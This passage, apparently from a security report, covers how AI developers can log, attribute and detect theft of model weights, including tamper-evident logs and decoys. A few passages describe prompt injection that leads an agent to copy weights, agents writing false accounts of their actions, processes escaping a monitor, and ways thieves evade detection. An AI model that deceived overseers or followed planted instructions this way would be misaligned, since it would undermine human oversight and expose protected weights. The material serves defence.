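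It helps to log when a read ends as well as when it starts. With a clock six seconds slow, the read in the example seems to run until 03:13:11, more than a minute after job 8820 ended, so the investigator would know that job 8820 couldn't have done all of it. The investigator would miss this mismatch if the log recorded only when the file was opened.

Developers should also measure and record each clock's error at regular intervals, so that investigators can correct old time stamps. A central log server can add its own arrival time to each record, which would help if an intruder changed a node's clock. But if two jobs run on a node at once, even accurate time stamps can't be used to tell which one read the file. Including a job number in the storage record identifies the job even when clocks are wrong or jobs overlap, and investigators can then use the time as a check.

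### What a signed request proves

AU-10, NIST's non-repudiation control, calls for proof of who acted, usually a digital signature. Kim's device holds a private key and uses it to sign her request for checkpoint 61. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone used Kim's private key to sign that exact request.

A signature made with Kim's key doesn't show that Kim was the one who used the key. An intruder might have copied it from a file, or malicious software on her laptop might have used it without copying it. A developer that treats the signature as proof could wrongly accuse her, and she would find it very hard to clear her name.

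Many systems use a bearer token instead, a digital pass that works for whoever presents it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on identity for AI agents, notes that bearer tokens and API keys (fixed passwords for software) don't prove identity. It recommends protocols that also make the sender prove possession of a private key, so that a thief who has copied only the token can't use it.

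Hardware security keys provide better evidence because the private key is designed never to leave the device, and the user normally has to touch the device to sign. At SL2, RAND asks for this check at every sensitive interaction, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. The developer would then know that someone had touched Kim's key within the past minute. Door records or cameras might help show who it was. Even then, malicious software could show Kim one request on her screen and send a different one to her key for signing.

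This works less well for queued jobs. Kim submitted job 8821 at 02:58, and nobody had to be present when it read the weights at 03:12. Her signature at submission should cover the checkpoint, the ticket number and a hash of the code the job will run. If someone changes the code before the job runs, it will no longer match the hash.

The system that issues credentials is a more serious weak point, because a thief who steals its signing key can sign a valid token in anyone's name, even if that person has done nothing. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens, got into US government email accounts, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

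To catch forged tokens, a developer can give every token a serial number and compare the tokens its storage service accepts with those its credential service issued. If the credential service has no record of issuing an accepted token, the token is probably forged. This works only if both services log successful requests and a thief cannot add false entries to the credential service's log.

### Two-party approval as evidence

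Under two-party authorization, one person requests access and another must approve it. Besides preventing some thefts, this produces evidence that doesn't depend on a single account. In the example, Osei can say what Kim asked for and why. The ticket also records the approved use, so an investigator can compare it with what actually happened. If the ticket allows an evaluation on four nodes and the storage log shows a copy to a laptop, the approval doesn't cover that read.

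Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It didn't specify in the announcement whether each job needs approval or only each person who wants direct access.

Nobody could approve the millions of separate reads in a large training run, so a developer would have to approve the whole run. That approval wouldn't show whether any particular read was proper. If an attacker inserted malicious code into the run in its third week, the reads by that code would be covered by the original approval.

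RAND's SL3 measures address part of this problem by requiring at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, in a check that cannot be bypassed. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code through which people access the weights. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. Such an attack would leave approvals from two employees in the log, although the same intruder had made both.

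Approvals are also weak evidence if people give them without thinking. NIST's blog post compares the problem to attacks that flood someone with login prompts until the person accepts one. If Osei approves 80 requests a day in two seconds each, his approval is weak evidence that he knew what Kim was doing. A developer could record how long each request was open and what the approver saw. It could also send approvers an occasional false request to check whether they reject it.

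The NIST catalogue covers this evidence in enhancement AU-10(3), which requires an organization to keep the credentials of whoever reviewed or released information as part of its chain of custody, the record of who has handled it. FedRAMP doesn't include this enhancement in any of its classes, so a developer would have to add it voluntarily.

### Limiting the number of people

Attribution is easier if fewer people could have made the read. For SL3, RAND suggests these limits:

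| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Run any code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out | 100 |
| Work directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Make copies of the weights | 20 |

At most 170 people have any of these kinds of access, since some may belong to more than one group. If someone makes an unauthorized copy through the official copying tool, investigators can start with 20 names.

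RAND also says that nobody should have permanent access and that people should have to renew their permissions periodically. This can shorten the list further. If only six of the 20 had valid permission on the night of the copy, investigators would look at those six first. To do this, the developer has to keep a history of permissions, because a record of current permissions doesn't show who had access that night.

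The limit on data also depends on correct attribution. RAND suggests that each researcher in the first group could have a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output. A person who controlled 20 researchers' accounts would have 20 quotas, and the log would show 20 people staying within their limits. RAND therefore recommends a firm cap, such as 50, on the number of accounts with a quota.

These limits don't cover everyone who could obtain the weights indirectly. An engineer who isn't on any list might maintain a software library that a privileged job loads, and could hide code in it that copies the weights. An outside attacker who exploits a software flaw wouldn't be on a list either. Investigators should start with the 20 names, then check the list of people who changed the job's code.

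### Naming a person for every AI agent

AI agents make attribution harder because there are so many of them and they choose many of their own actions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. Anthropic hasn't said how many of these agents could read model weights, and the number may be small.

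Anthropic analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. This is about 370 a second, or one every 80 seconds for each of the 30,000 agents. If a hypothetical 3,000 employees shared responsibility for the agents equally, each would have ten agents, which together would make nearly 11,000 decisions a day. Nobody could check that many, so naming someone as responsible for an agent can't mean that they approved each of its actions.

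Tying an agent's read to a person could mean that the person started the agent, chose its task and permissions, and has to answer for those choices. The record of the read would then need to name both the agent and the person. It should also include the model the agent was running, its task, and the agent that started it, if any. With those details, an investigator could distinguish an engineer who told an agent to copy a checkpoint from one whose agent copied it while trying to fix a failed test.

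A log can distinguish an agent's reads from a person's only if the agent has its own identity. NIST warns in a blog post that people often share their passwords with agents, or run agents on their computers under their own accounts. The log then records the agent's actions as the person's. NIST says this undermines non-repudiation and recommends that each agent have its own credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

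An agent's instructions may also come from someone other than the person who started it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. If an agent follows instructions in a bug report to copy checkpoint 61 to an outside address, the log could correctly record the agent and its owner without leading investigators to the attacker. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from, which would help investigators find the bug report.

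An agent's own explanation of why it read a file is a useful lead, but a compromised or deceptive agent could write a false one. The storage server and the credential service should therefore keep their own records of what the agent did. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, likewise argues that an agent's account of itself is a claim and not evidence. Parnes, who has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a security company, also criticizes US government guidance from October 2026 for omitting identity from its list of layers to monitor.

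Anthropic already has a system that could produce such a record. According to Mint, every agent action on the platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, or roughly 21,000 decisions that month. A second system reviews activity afterward and sends about 50 cases a week to people. If the online monitor recorded each request for weights along with the agent's identity and owner, it would fill much of the gap between the storage log and the person. This record wouldn't cover agents on other platforms or a process that had escaped the monitor.

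NIST is still working out how AI agent identity should work. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how to tie its actions to a person's authorization. They also asked how to make agents log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof form. Their paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

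*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record it can't change. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles. The project is still open for comment, according to its official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI). A developer that wants to attribute weight reads to agents now will have to design much of the system itself.

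Developers also have to decide whether agents count toward RAND's limits on people. If one of the 20 people who can copy weights passes that permission to ten agents, 30 people and programs can make copies, though the list still has 20 names. The simplest rule for copying is to let agents prepare a request but require one person to submit it and another to approve it.

### Privacy and employment law

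A log that ties every read to a person may also show when employees start work, how often they take breaks and who works at night. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, such records are personal data. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting them, has to tell staff about them, and may keep them only as long as necessary. In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance.

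US rules vary by state and are often looser, but NIST's control for recording whole user sessions, AU-14, still requires organizations to consult lawyers. RAND recommends telling employees that the developer monitors their use of the weights, which also helps meet legal requirements for notice.

A developer can reduce the intrusion without losing the evidence. It can limit detailed records to systems that hold weights and ban managers from using those records to judge performance. It can also replace names in the main log with codes and keep the list that matches codes to people in a separate system, where two people must approve opening it. Analysts could still notice that one person had read five checkpoints in a night, but they would learn the name only if they had a reason to investigate. The developer would have to keep the list for as long as the log, or the older records would no longer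 identify anyone.

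## Keeping records that an intruder or administrator cannot alter

The five records that tied a read to A. Kim are only useful if nobody has changed them. On an ordinary Linux machine, someone with root access can often edit or delete logs without leaving a trace. A developer can use cryptography to reveal such changes and can store the records separately to keep them out of an intruder's reach. Neither measure helps if a record was false when it was written.

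### Who might change the log, and how

An intruder with root on node 206 controls a machine that produces records. A dishonest log administrator controls the server that keeps them. A state hacking group might control both. Any of them might want to:

- delete the record of a read
- change it, for example by replacing the job number
- insert a false record that blames someone else
- withhold it, so that it arrives late or never

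Log tampering is common. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta et al., 2020) cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists have found altered logs during an investigation. It also notes that some widely available hacking tools can gain root and wipe the related logs with a single command.

Once an intruder has root on a machine, new records from ordinary software on that machine cannot be trusted. Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* therefore aims to protect only the records made before the intruder gained root.

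### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record's hash (the short code that changes if the record does) also covers the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with the record. If a thief changes record 500 in a log of 1,000 records, the hash stored with it no longer matches. If the thief corrects that hash, the hash stored with record 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or inserting a record in the middle has the same effect.

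However, H is public, so the thief can recompute all 501 affected hashes in well under a second. The chain works only if someone keeps a recent hash where the thief can't change it. If the security team has a copy of hash 1,000 on another machine, the thief can't produce an altered log that ends in the same hash. The thief can still change or remove any records added since the team last copied a hash.

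### Tags that a later intruder cannot forge

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. An intruder with root can read the key from memory, so the machine has to replace it after each record:

tag(i) = MAC(K(i), r(i))

K(i+1) = H(K(i))

The machine then erases K(i). An intruder who arrives after record 1,000 finds only K(1001), and can't run the hash function backwards to get the earlier keys. The auditor keeps the first key on another machine and computes the rest from it. Mishra and Sekar credit Bellare and Yee with first formalizing this idea, known as forward security, for audit logs.

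Some designs save computing time by changing the key less often. Paccagnella and colleagues point out that this exposes recent records to forgery. If the key changes every 10,000 records and an intruder breaks in after the first 9,000, the intruder can use the key in memory to forge all 9,000.

An intruder may also be able to cut records off the end of the log. Suppose the machine keeps a running tag that covers all records so far and stores a copy of it after each new record. An intruder could delete the last 50 of 1,000 records and present the copy stored after record 950 as the latest tag. Zhao and colleagues show that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, is open to this attack. Their system, Nitro, stores the running tag only occasionally and encrypts it with a key that it then erases. The auditor can recompute that key and use the stored tags to determine how much of a damaged log is intact.

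In KennyLoggings and its successor QuickLog2, if an overloaded machine drops one record, every later tag fails the check, because the auditor moves to the next key with each record received. WinSeal, built by Mishra and Sekar, numbers its records and chooses each key by number, so the auditor can check record 5,124 even if record 5,123 is missing.

Ordinary crashes can also look like tampering. *HardLog* notes that a crash may destroy tags or records still in memory, which makes the integrity check fail. On a cluster that fails 80 times a day, staff might soon ignore failed checks.

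Anyone who has the first key can forge the whole log, so the administrators of the logged machine shouldn't have it. WinSeal switches to a new starting key every 65,536 records and sends it to the log server inside the log itself, so a dishonest administrator of that server could forge tags. Mishra and Sekar assume that no attacker can reach the server.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for a server that nobody trusts. The server builds a Merkle tree by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash covers the whole log. It signs a new root each time it adds a record.

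To prove that a record is in the log, the server sends the record and one neighboring hash from each level of the tree. The auditor combines them step by step and checks that the result equals the signed root. For a log of n records, the proof needs about log₂(n) hashes. Logging every mebibyte read in the Llama 3 example would produce fewer than 2.5 billion records. Even with 2.5 billion, a proof needs only 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1 KB.

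To check a record in a hash chain, an auditor has to follow every link from that record to the end of the log. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this takes 800 MB of data for a randomly chosen record in a log of 80 million, compared with 3 KB for their prototype.

The server can also prove that it has only added records since an earlier root. Suppose yesterday's root covered three records and today's covers seven. The server sends five hashes:

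1. a hash of records 1 and 2 together
2. a hash of record 3
3. a hash of record 4
4. a hash of records 5 and 6 together
5. a hash of record 7

In a consistency proof, the auditor rebuilds yesterday's root from the first two hashes and today's root from all five. If both match the signed roots, the first three records haven't changed.

The prototype added 1,750 records a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. If all 16,384 processes in the Llama 3 cluster opened a checkpoint at once, the prototype would need about nine seconds to add the records, or under two with separate signing. It would be much too slow to record every system call. Each server could instead keep its own hash chain of system calls and send the latest hash to the tree once a second. With 2,048 servers, the tree would receive a manageable 2,048 entries a second.

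Merkle trees already have a large practical use. Certificate Transparency uses them to log the certificates that prove websites' identities (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

A hash tree can also help a developer comply with privacy law. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted. A developer could then remove expired personal data without letting a thief pass off the deletion of a recent access record as part of the same process.

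### Witnesses against a log with two histories

A dishonest log administrator could keep two versions of the log, giving the storage server that reported Kim's read a version that includes it and the security team a version that omits it. Each version would have its own signed root, and all the proofs would be correct.

The two groups can discover this only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients send every signed root to auditors, who compare them, or that the server publish its roots.

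A developer could also appoint independent witnesses. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers then reject any root without enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses an administrator must corrupt to get two conflicting roots accepted. If readers accept three signatures out of five, the two roots need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must sign both, and the administrator needs to corrupt only one. If readers require four out of five, the administrator must corrupt three.

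Witnesses see only hashes, not the records, so an outside auditing firm or another AI developer could serve as one. But weight-access records are fairly predictable, so an outsider could guess one, hash it and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

A witness can't detect that the server never added a record to the tree, so the machine that sent the record, or someone acting for it, has to request proof that the record is there.

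Custos, a system built by Paccagnella and colleagues, has the logged machines audit each other by challenging randomly chosen peers to prove that their logs are intact. In a test with 100 machines, this added 3% to network traffic. Custos works well against an intruder who controls a few machines, but an administrator who runs all of them is harder to guard against. A witness outside the company would be better in that case.

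### Storage that refuses changes

If a thief deletes the record of a read, cryptography may show that something is missing, but it can't restore the record. The investigator then has to assume that the thief took as much as they could have.

The simplest protection is a separate log server that lets other machines add records but never change or delete them. One option in the NIST catalogue, AU-9(7), is to run a different operating system on that server, so that the same flaw is less likely to give an intruder access to both the server and the machines sending it records. FedRAMP doesn't include AU-9(7) in any of its classes.

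The log server can keep its records in write-once object storage. Cloud providers typically offer a strict mode, in which even the customer's administrators can't delete an object until its retention period ends, and a looser mode that selected administrators can override. A weight log should use the strict mode. Write-once storage protects each version of an object but may not stop someone from uploading a false newer version, so investigators should check for older ones. The log should also have its own cloud account, since someone who can close an account may be able to destroy everything in it.

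Write-once drives don't depend on a cloud provider's software. However, *HardLog* points out that staff must replace them when they fill up, and that data read through a compromised machine may not have come from the drive.

A one-way network link, or data diode, protects the log server from the cluster. It might be an optical fiber with only a transmitter on the cluster's side and only a receiver on the server's side. An intruder in the cluster can send false records through it, but can't log in to the server or read anything back.

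The sender also cannot receive confirmation that a record arrived, so it may need to send each one more than once. It cannot receive proof that the record is in the Merkle tree either, so a developer can send the same data to a second receiver, run by a different team, which checks the tree on the sender's behalf.

The developer needs write-once storage as well as two-person approval for deletions, because an administrator with root access to the log server could bypass the approval software and erase the disk.

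### Trusted hardware and what protection costs

Records often have to stay for a while on the machine that made them. Custos protects them there with an enclave, an isolated area of the processor also used in confidential computing. The enclave adds each record to a running hash and signs the result only when an auditor asks. Because it doesn't sign every record, it could handle over 1 million a second, compared with 1,266 for an earlier enclave design on the same hardware. Anyone can check the signature without a key that could forge it, which would matter if a developer used the log as evidence against an employee.

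An intruder may be able to restart an enclave from an old saved copy, so that it loses track of recent records. A hardware counter can reveal this, but Paccagnella and colleagues note that these counters wear out after about a million updates. If a server made 17,000 records a second and updated the counter every 50 records, as one earlier design did, the counter would last 49 minutes.

*HardLog* instead attaches a small separate computer to each machine by USB. This device accepts new records and blocks changes to old ones. The machine waits until the device has every record so far before starting a program or changing a permission. Records of other events, including file reads, reach the device within 15 milliseconds.

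A developer should also make the machine wait for the log record to be written before it opens a weight file. In the HardLog tests, writing one small block over USB took about 90 microseconds. A server in the Llama 3 example opens the checkpoint about 70 times a day, so it would wait about 6 milliseconds a day. Doing the same for 17,000 system calls a second would be impossible, because it would take 1.5 seconds of waiting per second.

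Nitro and WinSeal are software and need no special hardware. The table compares all four designs.

| Design | Protection | Measured slowdown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custos | Running hash in an enclave | 2–7%, compared with ordinary logging | Records that haven't reached the enclave |
| HardLog | Separate device | 6.3%, compared with no logging | Extra hardware on every server |
| Nitro | Forward-secure tags | About 6% | Records can wait a second or more on the machine |
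| WinSeal | Fast transfer to a log server, with optional tags | 9.5%, or 15% with tags | Needs a reliable network to preserve records |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The Custos figure excludes the slowdown from the logging that Custos builds on, and Mishra and Sekar found that auditd could itself slow programs by over 300%. The workloads also differ. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 had slowdowns of around 10% in their own papers, but up to about 3,000% when Mishra and Sekar tested them with far more events.

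These designs are also still at the research stage. Microsoft archived the HardLog prototype's code in August 2025, so a developer that wanted such a device would probably have to build its own.

### How the sealing interval limits the loss

The sealing interval is the time between an event and the moment its record is safe. A record that must survive is safe once it reaches storage that the intruder can't change. An intruder who gains root therefore can't erase the record of anything they did more than one sealing interval earlier.

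Mishra and Sekar tested 15 recent methods of gaining root on Linux, and the three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to gain root and shut down the logging program. Under heavy load, auditd took 1 to 10 seconds to write records to disk. Sekar's earlier tool, eAudit, had a delay of about 75 milliseconds under heavy load but about 7 seconds on an idle machine, because each processor core stored its own records and idle cores didn't pass them on. This might affect GPU servers, where many processor cores could be idle while the GPUs work. WinSeal avoids this delay by letting active cores collect records from idle ones, and it usually gets records to the log server in under 5 milliseconds.

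The table shows how much of the log an intruder could erase at different sealing intervals if a server makes 17,000 system calls and reads 5 gigabytes of weights each second.

| Sealing interval | Records at risk | Weights read in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (auditd at its slowest) | 170,000 | 50 GB |
| 75 milliseconds (eAudit under heavy load) | 1,275 | 375 MB |
| 15 milliseconds (HardLog's limit) | 255 | 75 MB |
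| 5 milliseconds (WinSeal) | 85 | 25 MB |

Suppose a thief with an ordinary account reads 350 gigabytes from 03:12:07 to 03:13:17, then gains root at 03:13:20 to hide the evidence. With a 10-second interval, all records from before 03:13:10 are safe, so the thief can erase the records of the last 35 gigabytes but not the first 315. With a two-minute interval, the thief can erase the records of the whole read.

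The server should also record the opening of the file immediately and add a summary later. If it writes only a summary when the read ends at 03:13:17, the thief can erase that record even with the 10-second interval.

If the thief gains root before reading the weights, no sealing interval on that node will help. The evidence then has to come from the storage server and the key service, which the thief doesn't control.

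Zhao and colleagues argue that a signed record can safely stay in memory, since an intruder with root access could erase a local file just as easily. That is reasonable if the goal is to detect tampering. Mishra and Sekar object that some attackers only want to hide what they did, and don't mind if the victim knows someone erased the log. A thief who has already copied the weights may well be one of them, so a developer should send records of access to the weights off the machine as fast as it can.

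### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Sequence numbers reveal missing records. If the log server receives records 5,122 and 5,124 from node 206, it can detect that 5,123 is missing. Sequence numbers don't reveal that a machine has stopped sending records altogether, because no later record arrives to show a gap.

A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. It should contain the latest sequence number and hash, with a tag. If node 206 sends one every 10 seconds and the log server raises an alarm after three are missing, an intruder who cuts the connection has about 30 seconds before the alarm, enough to read 150 gigabytes at 5 gigabytes a second.

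At this rate, 12,500 servers send 1,250 heartbeats a second, which is a small load. Harmless failures will also stop heartbeats, so the developer should automatically check each silent machine against the scheduler's list of failed machines. A machine that has stopped sending heartbeats but is still running a job deserves urgent attention.

An intruder with root access can keep sending valid heartbeats that report nothing unusual. To catch this, the developer has to compare the heartbeats with records from another source. If node 206 reports no weight reads all night but storage server 14 logged sending it 350 gigabytes of a checkpoint, one of the two records is wrong.

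### Records that are missing or false from the start

These methods protect only records that have been written. If a storage administrator turns off logging for one folder, or the weights move by RDMA, an access may go unrecorded and the log would still pass every check.

A valid tag shows only that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed. The system will also seal a false record, such as one in which an intruder with root has made a read look like another job's, and an investigator might then trust that record more because its tag is valid.

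The methods also assume that the machine has not been compromised when logging begins. Mishra and Sekar assume that no attacker has root at that point or for a few seconds afterward. An attacker who tampered with the software that every server loads at startup would break this assumption across the whole cluster. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the software's signature at each startup, ideally with remote attestation.

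Comparing records from separate machines is again the best protection. To hide a theft from an encrypted store, an intruder would have to falsify the records of the node, the storage server and the key service so that they still agree. This is much harder if different teams run the three systems and no single account can administer them all.

### The log as a target

A detailed log of weight access would be useful to a thief because it shows where every registered checkpoint is stored, who can read the weights or approve access, and when large reads are normal. Someone planning a theft could use it to choose which employee to trick and when to start copying. Old logs might also reveal forgotten copies, and records sometimes contain passwords or tokens by mistake.

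The developer should encrypt the log, limit who can read it, and log those reads too. Few people need the whole log. For example, an engineer investigating a slow job could see that job's records without seeing every checkpoint's location. The record of reads should go to a separate team, because otherwise the people it covers could hide their own searches.

The logging software is also a target, because it often runs with root access on every machine. If the central log server can send commands or updates to that software, an intruder who takes over the server may gain control of the whole cluster. Machines should send records to the server without accepting instructions from it. Updates to the logging software should get the same two-person review as other sensitive code.

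Attackers can also put harmful text into the records, for example by choosing a file name that exploits a flaw in the program analysts use to view the log. This is a particular concern for organizations that use AI agents to review their records, as Anthropic plans to do, because a file name could contain hidden instructions to the agent. An agent that reviews logs should therefore be unable to change them or grant access to weights.

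### A layered design for a weight store

A developer could combine these defenses. Even the strictest would add little overhead, because the log of weight files being opened is small.

| Layer | Attacker it answers | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The node, storage server and key service each record every read they can observe | An intruder with root on one node | Control of all three, or a route that none of them covers |
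| Each source numbers its records, adds forward-secure tags and sends heartbeats | An intruder who later tries to edit, cut or withhold earlier records | False records made after the takeover |
| Each source sends weight records at once over a one-way link to two receivers | An intruder who wants to erase records or attack the log server from the cluster | Gaining root within the sealing interval |
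| The log server keeps a Merkle tree, and outside witnesses sign its root every minute | A log administrator who changes old records or shows two histories | Changes made before the next signature, unless the second receiver notices |
| Write-once storage keeps the records for five years, with a copy at another site | An administrator or intruder who wants to delete old records | Destruction of both copies |
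| Encryption and restricted searches protect the contents | A spy who wants a map of the weights | An authorized analyst who leaks what they see |

RAND asks for hardware protection of logs only at SL4, but a developer could install HardLog-style devices on the servers that store weights long before reaching that level, without installing them on every GPU node.

The layers work best if different people control them. If one administrator can change the storage server's log settings, replace the software at both receivers and close the cloud account, that person can defeat most of the design alone. The developer should split those powers among at least three people in different teams, and have the outside witnesses report any problem to someone senior to all of them.

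## Telling theft from ordinary use

Even a complete, unaltered log consists almost entirely of legitimate reads. If 50,000 jobs load the weights in a day and a thief controls one, someone has to pick out that job. A developer can try to build a better detector, but will usually gain more by allowing fewer ways to read the weights.

### What a theft might look like

Most reads of a frontier model's weights come from training jobs, inference servers, evaluation jobs and programs that convert checkpoints. The security team should investigate if an ordinary copying tool opens a checkpoint or someone's laptop fetches one, though the cause will often be an engineer fixing something by hand. A careful thief would hide the copying code inside an evaluation job to avoid attention.

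A read may also have no matching entry in the scheduler's records. If storage server 14 sent 350 gigabytes to node 206 while the scheduler listed that node as idle, someone may have logged in directly or used a stolen credential. However, a three-second clock error produced the same mismatch in the earlier example, and maintenance staff sometimes test a repaired node by loading a model on it. The developer can remove most of these false alarms by correcting for clock errors and requiring maintenance staff to submit their tests as jobs.

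Weights normally move between the same few places, so a copy to a storage bucket that has never held them stands out. Developers add legitimate destinations when they open a data center or start using another cloud provider, but they plan these changes well ahead and can approve the new destinations before copying weights there. An alert for unapproved destinations won't catch a thief who already controls an approved one.

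The amount of data a job reads can also be suspicious. An evaluation of the 1.4-terabyte Kimi K3 has to read the model once. If the job reads 2.8 terabytes, it may have loaded the model and then copied it, or it may have crashed and restarted, which the scheduler's records would show. This check fails if the thief's code copies the weights out of memory after the normal load, because the job then reads only the expected amount.

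Theft is harder to notice when the weights are taken in small amounts. At RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte a month, one account would need 1,400 months to take a 1,400-gigabyte model, but 50 accounts would need only 28. The developer therefore has to add up the output for each model across all accounts and over several years. For direct reads of a file, it could also record which parts each account has read. Colleagues working separately would probably read many of the same parts, whereas a thief who controls several accounts has no reason to read any part twice.

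A mismatch between badge records and a login can also reveal a thief, as in the earlier example of the locked room. For remote workers, the developer has only a network address, which an attacker can fake by connecting through a server in the right city.

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, so they are much more convincing evidence of theft in combination. A copy to a new bucket might be a planned move, but it probably isn't if there is no approval ticket and the engineer resigned yesterday.

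### Fixed rules, baselines and decoys

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a read meets a set condition, such as coming from a machine outside the cluster. Fixed rules work from the first day, and an analyst can see why an alert went off. But they miss any theft that their writers didn't anticipate, and someone who knows the rules can stay within them. For example, if the limit for a single transfer is 100 gigabytes, a thief can take the 4-bit Kimi K3 in 15 smaller transfers.

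A statistical baseline describes what is normal for each account, job type or machine, and the system flags large departures from it. This can catch thefts that no rule covers, for example by flagging an engineer who suddenly starts reading another team's checkpoints. But unusual reads are common in a large cluster. Suppose the amount of data read per job followed a bell curve, and the system flagged any job more than three standard deviations above the average. Out of 50,000 legitimate jobs a day, it would flag about 68. Real workloads have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the number would probably be higher, and it would jump whenever the developer launched a new model.

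If a thief was already copying weights when the system learned what was normal, the baseline will include the copying. A thief can get a similar result by increasing the amount copied a little each week.

A decoy is a fake checkpoint that no job has any reason to read, so any read of it is suspicious, whichever account made it. Decoys are cheap if the real checkpoints are encrypted, because the developer can fill them with random data, which looks like well-encrypted data. At the illustrative storage price of $20 per terabyte per month used earlier, a 1.4-terabyte decoy costs $28 a month. The developer can also create a key for the decoy in the key service and set an alert for any request to use it.

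Decoys produce some false alarms, because backup programs and RAND's recommended searches for stray copies read every file they find. The developer has to exempt these programs, which makes them attractive to an attacker. The bigger problem is that a decoy catches only someone who doesn't know which file to take. If 5 of 70 checkpoints are decoys, a thief who copies one at random has a 7% chance of taking a decoy, and a thief who copies ten at random has a 55% chance of taking at least one. An engineer who works on the model knows which checkpoint is real, and a thief who takes the weights from GPU memory never opens a file.

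A developer can use all three methods together. Decoys are suited to detecting outsiders who are exploring the system, rules to detecting actions that should never happen, and baselines to detecting insiders who abuse access they already have. But baselines are also the most likely to produce more alerts than reviewers can handle.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 weight-loading jobs a day and has one theft a year. Its detector flags 99% of thefts and 0.1% of legitimate jobs. Over a year, the detector wrongly flags 18,250 of 18.25 million legitimate jobs, or about 18,000 false alarms for each theft it catches.

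Now suppose the developer restricts how jobs may read the weights, so that only 20 reads a day fall outside the standard route. If the developer checks only those reads, even a much worse detector, which wrongly flags 5% of legitimate reads, produces only 365 false alarms a year, or about 370 for each theft it catches.

| | Check every job | Check only non-standard reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads checked per day | 50,000 | 20 |
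| Honest reads wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 5% |
| False alarms per day | 50 | 1 |
| False alarms per theft caught | About 18,000 | About 370 |

To get the same result while checking every job, the developer would need a detector that flagged only one honest job in 50,000, a false-alarm rate 50 times lower than the original detector's. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly matter, because there is only one theft a year to find.

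The main problem with the false alarms is that people stop paying attention. An analyst who has dismissed thousands of alarms in a row will expect the next one to be false too, and may close the real one after a glance. The money matters less. If each false alarm takes half an hour to investigate at $100 an hour, 18,000 of them cost about $900,000, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model.

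With only 20 non-standard reads a day, the developer hardly needs a detector. Checking all of them at half an hour each would take ten hours a day, which two people could manage.

This arithmetic assumes that the theft is one of the 20. If the thief hides in a standard job, nobody checks it. If half of all thefts happened that way, the developer would have about 740 false alarms for each theft it caught, and would miss half the thefts entirely. The standard route therefore has to be one that a thief can't easily use. For example, the developer could require standard jobs to:

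- run reviewed and signed code
- load weights only through an approved program that puts them in GPU memory
- run on machines that can't connect to outside addresses
- carry a ticket that names the checkpoint

A thief would then have to break one of these restrictions or use a non-standard read, which someone will check. A determined attacker might still get malicious code through the review, so it makes sense to keep a few fixed rules and decoys on the standard route as well.

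Narrowing also takes away some of researchers' freedom to try things quickly, and it works only if exceptions are rare. The numbers in the example are invented, and a developer whose research is less uniform might have 2,000 non-standard reads a day. At a false alarm rate of 5%, that would mean 100 false alarms a day, twice as many as the better detector would produce by checking all 50,000 jobs.

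### What Google had logged about Linwei Ding

Two well-documented cases, neither involving the theft of model weights, show how people have used access records against real intruders. In one, an engineer took documents about AI hardware, and in the other, hackers read government email.

Linwei Ding, probably the engineer Thiergart mentioned in her talk, worked at Google on software for its AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

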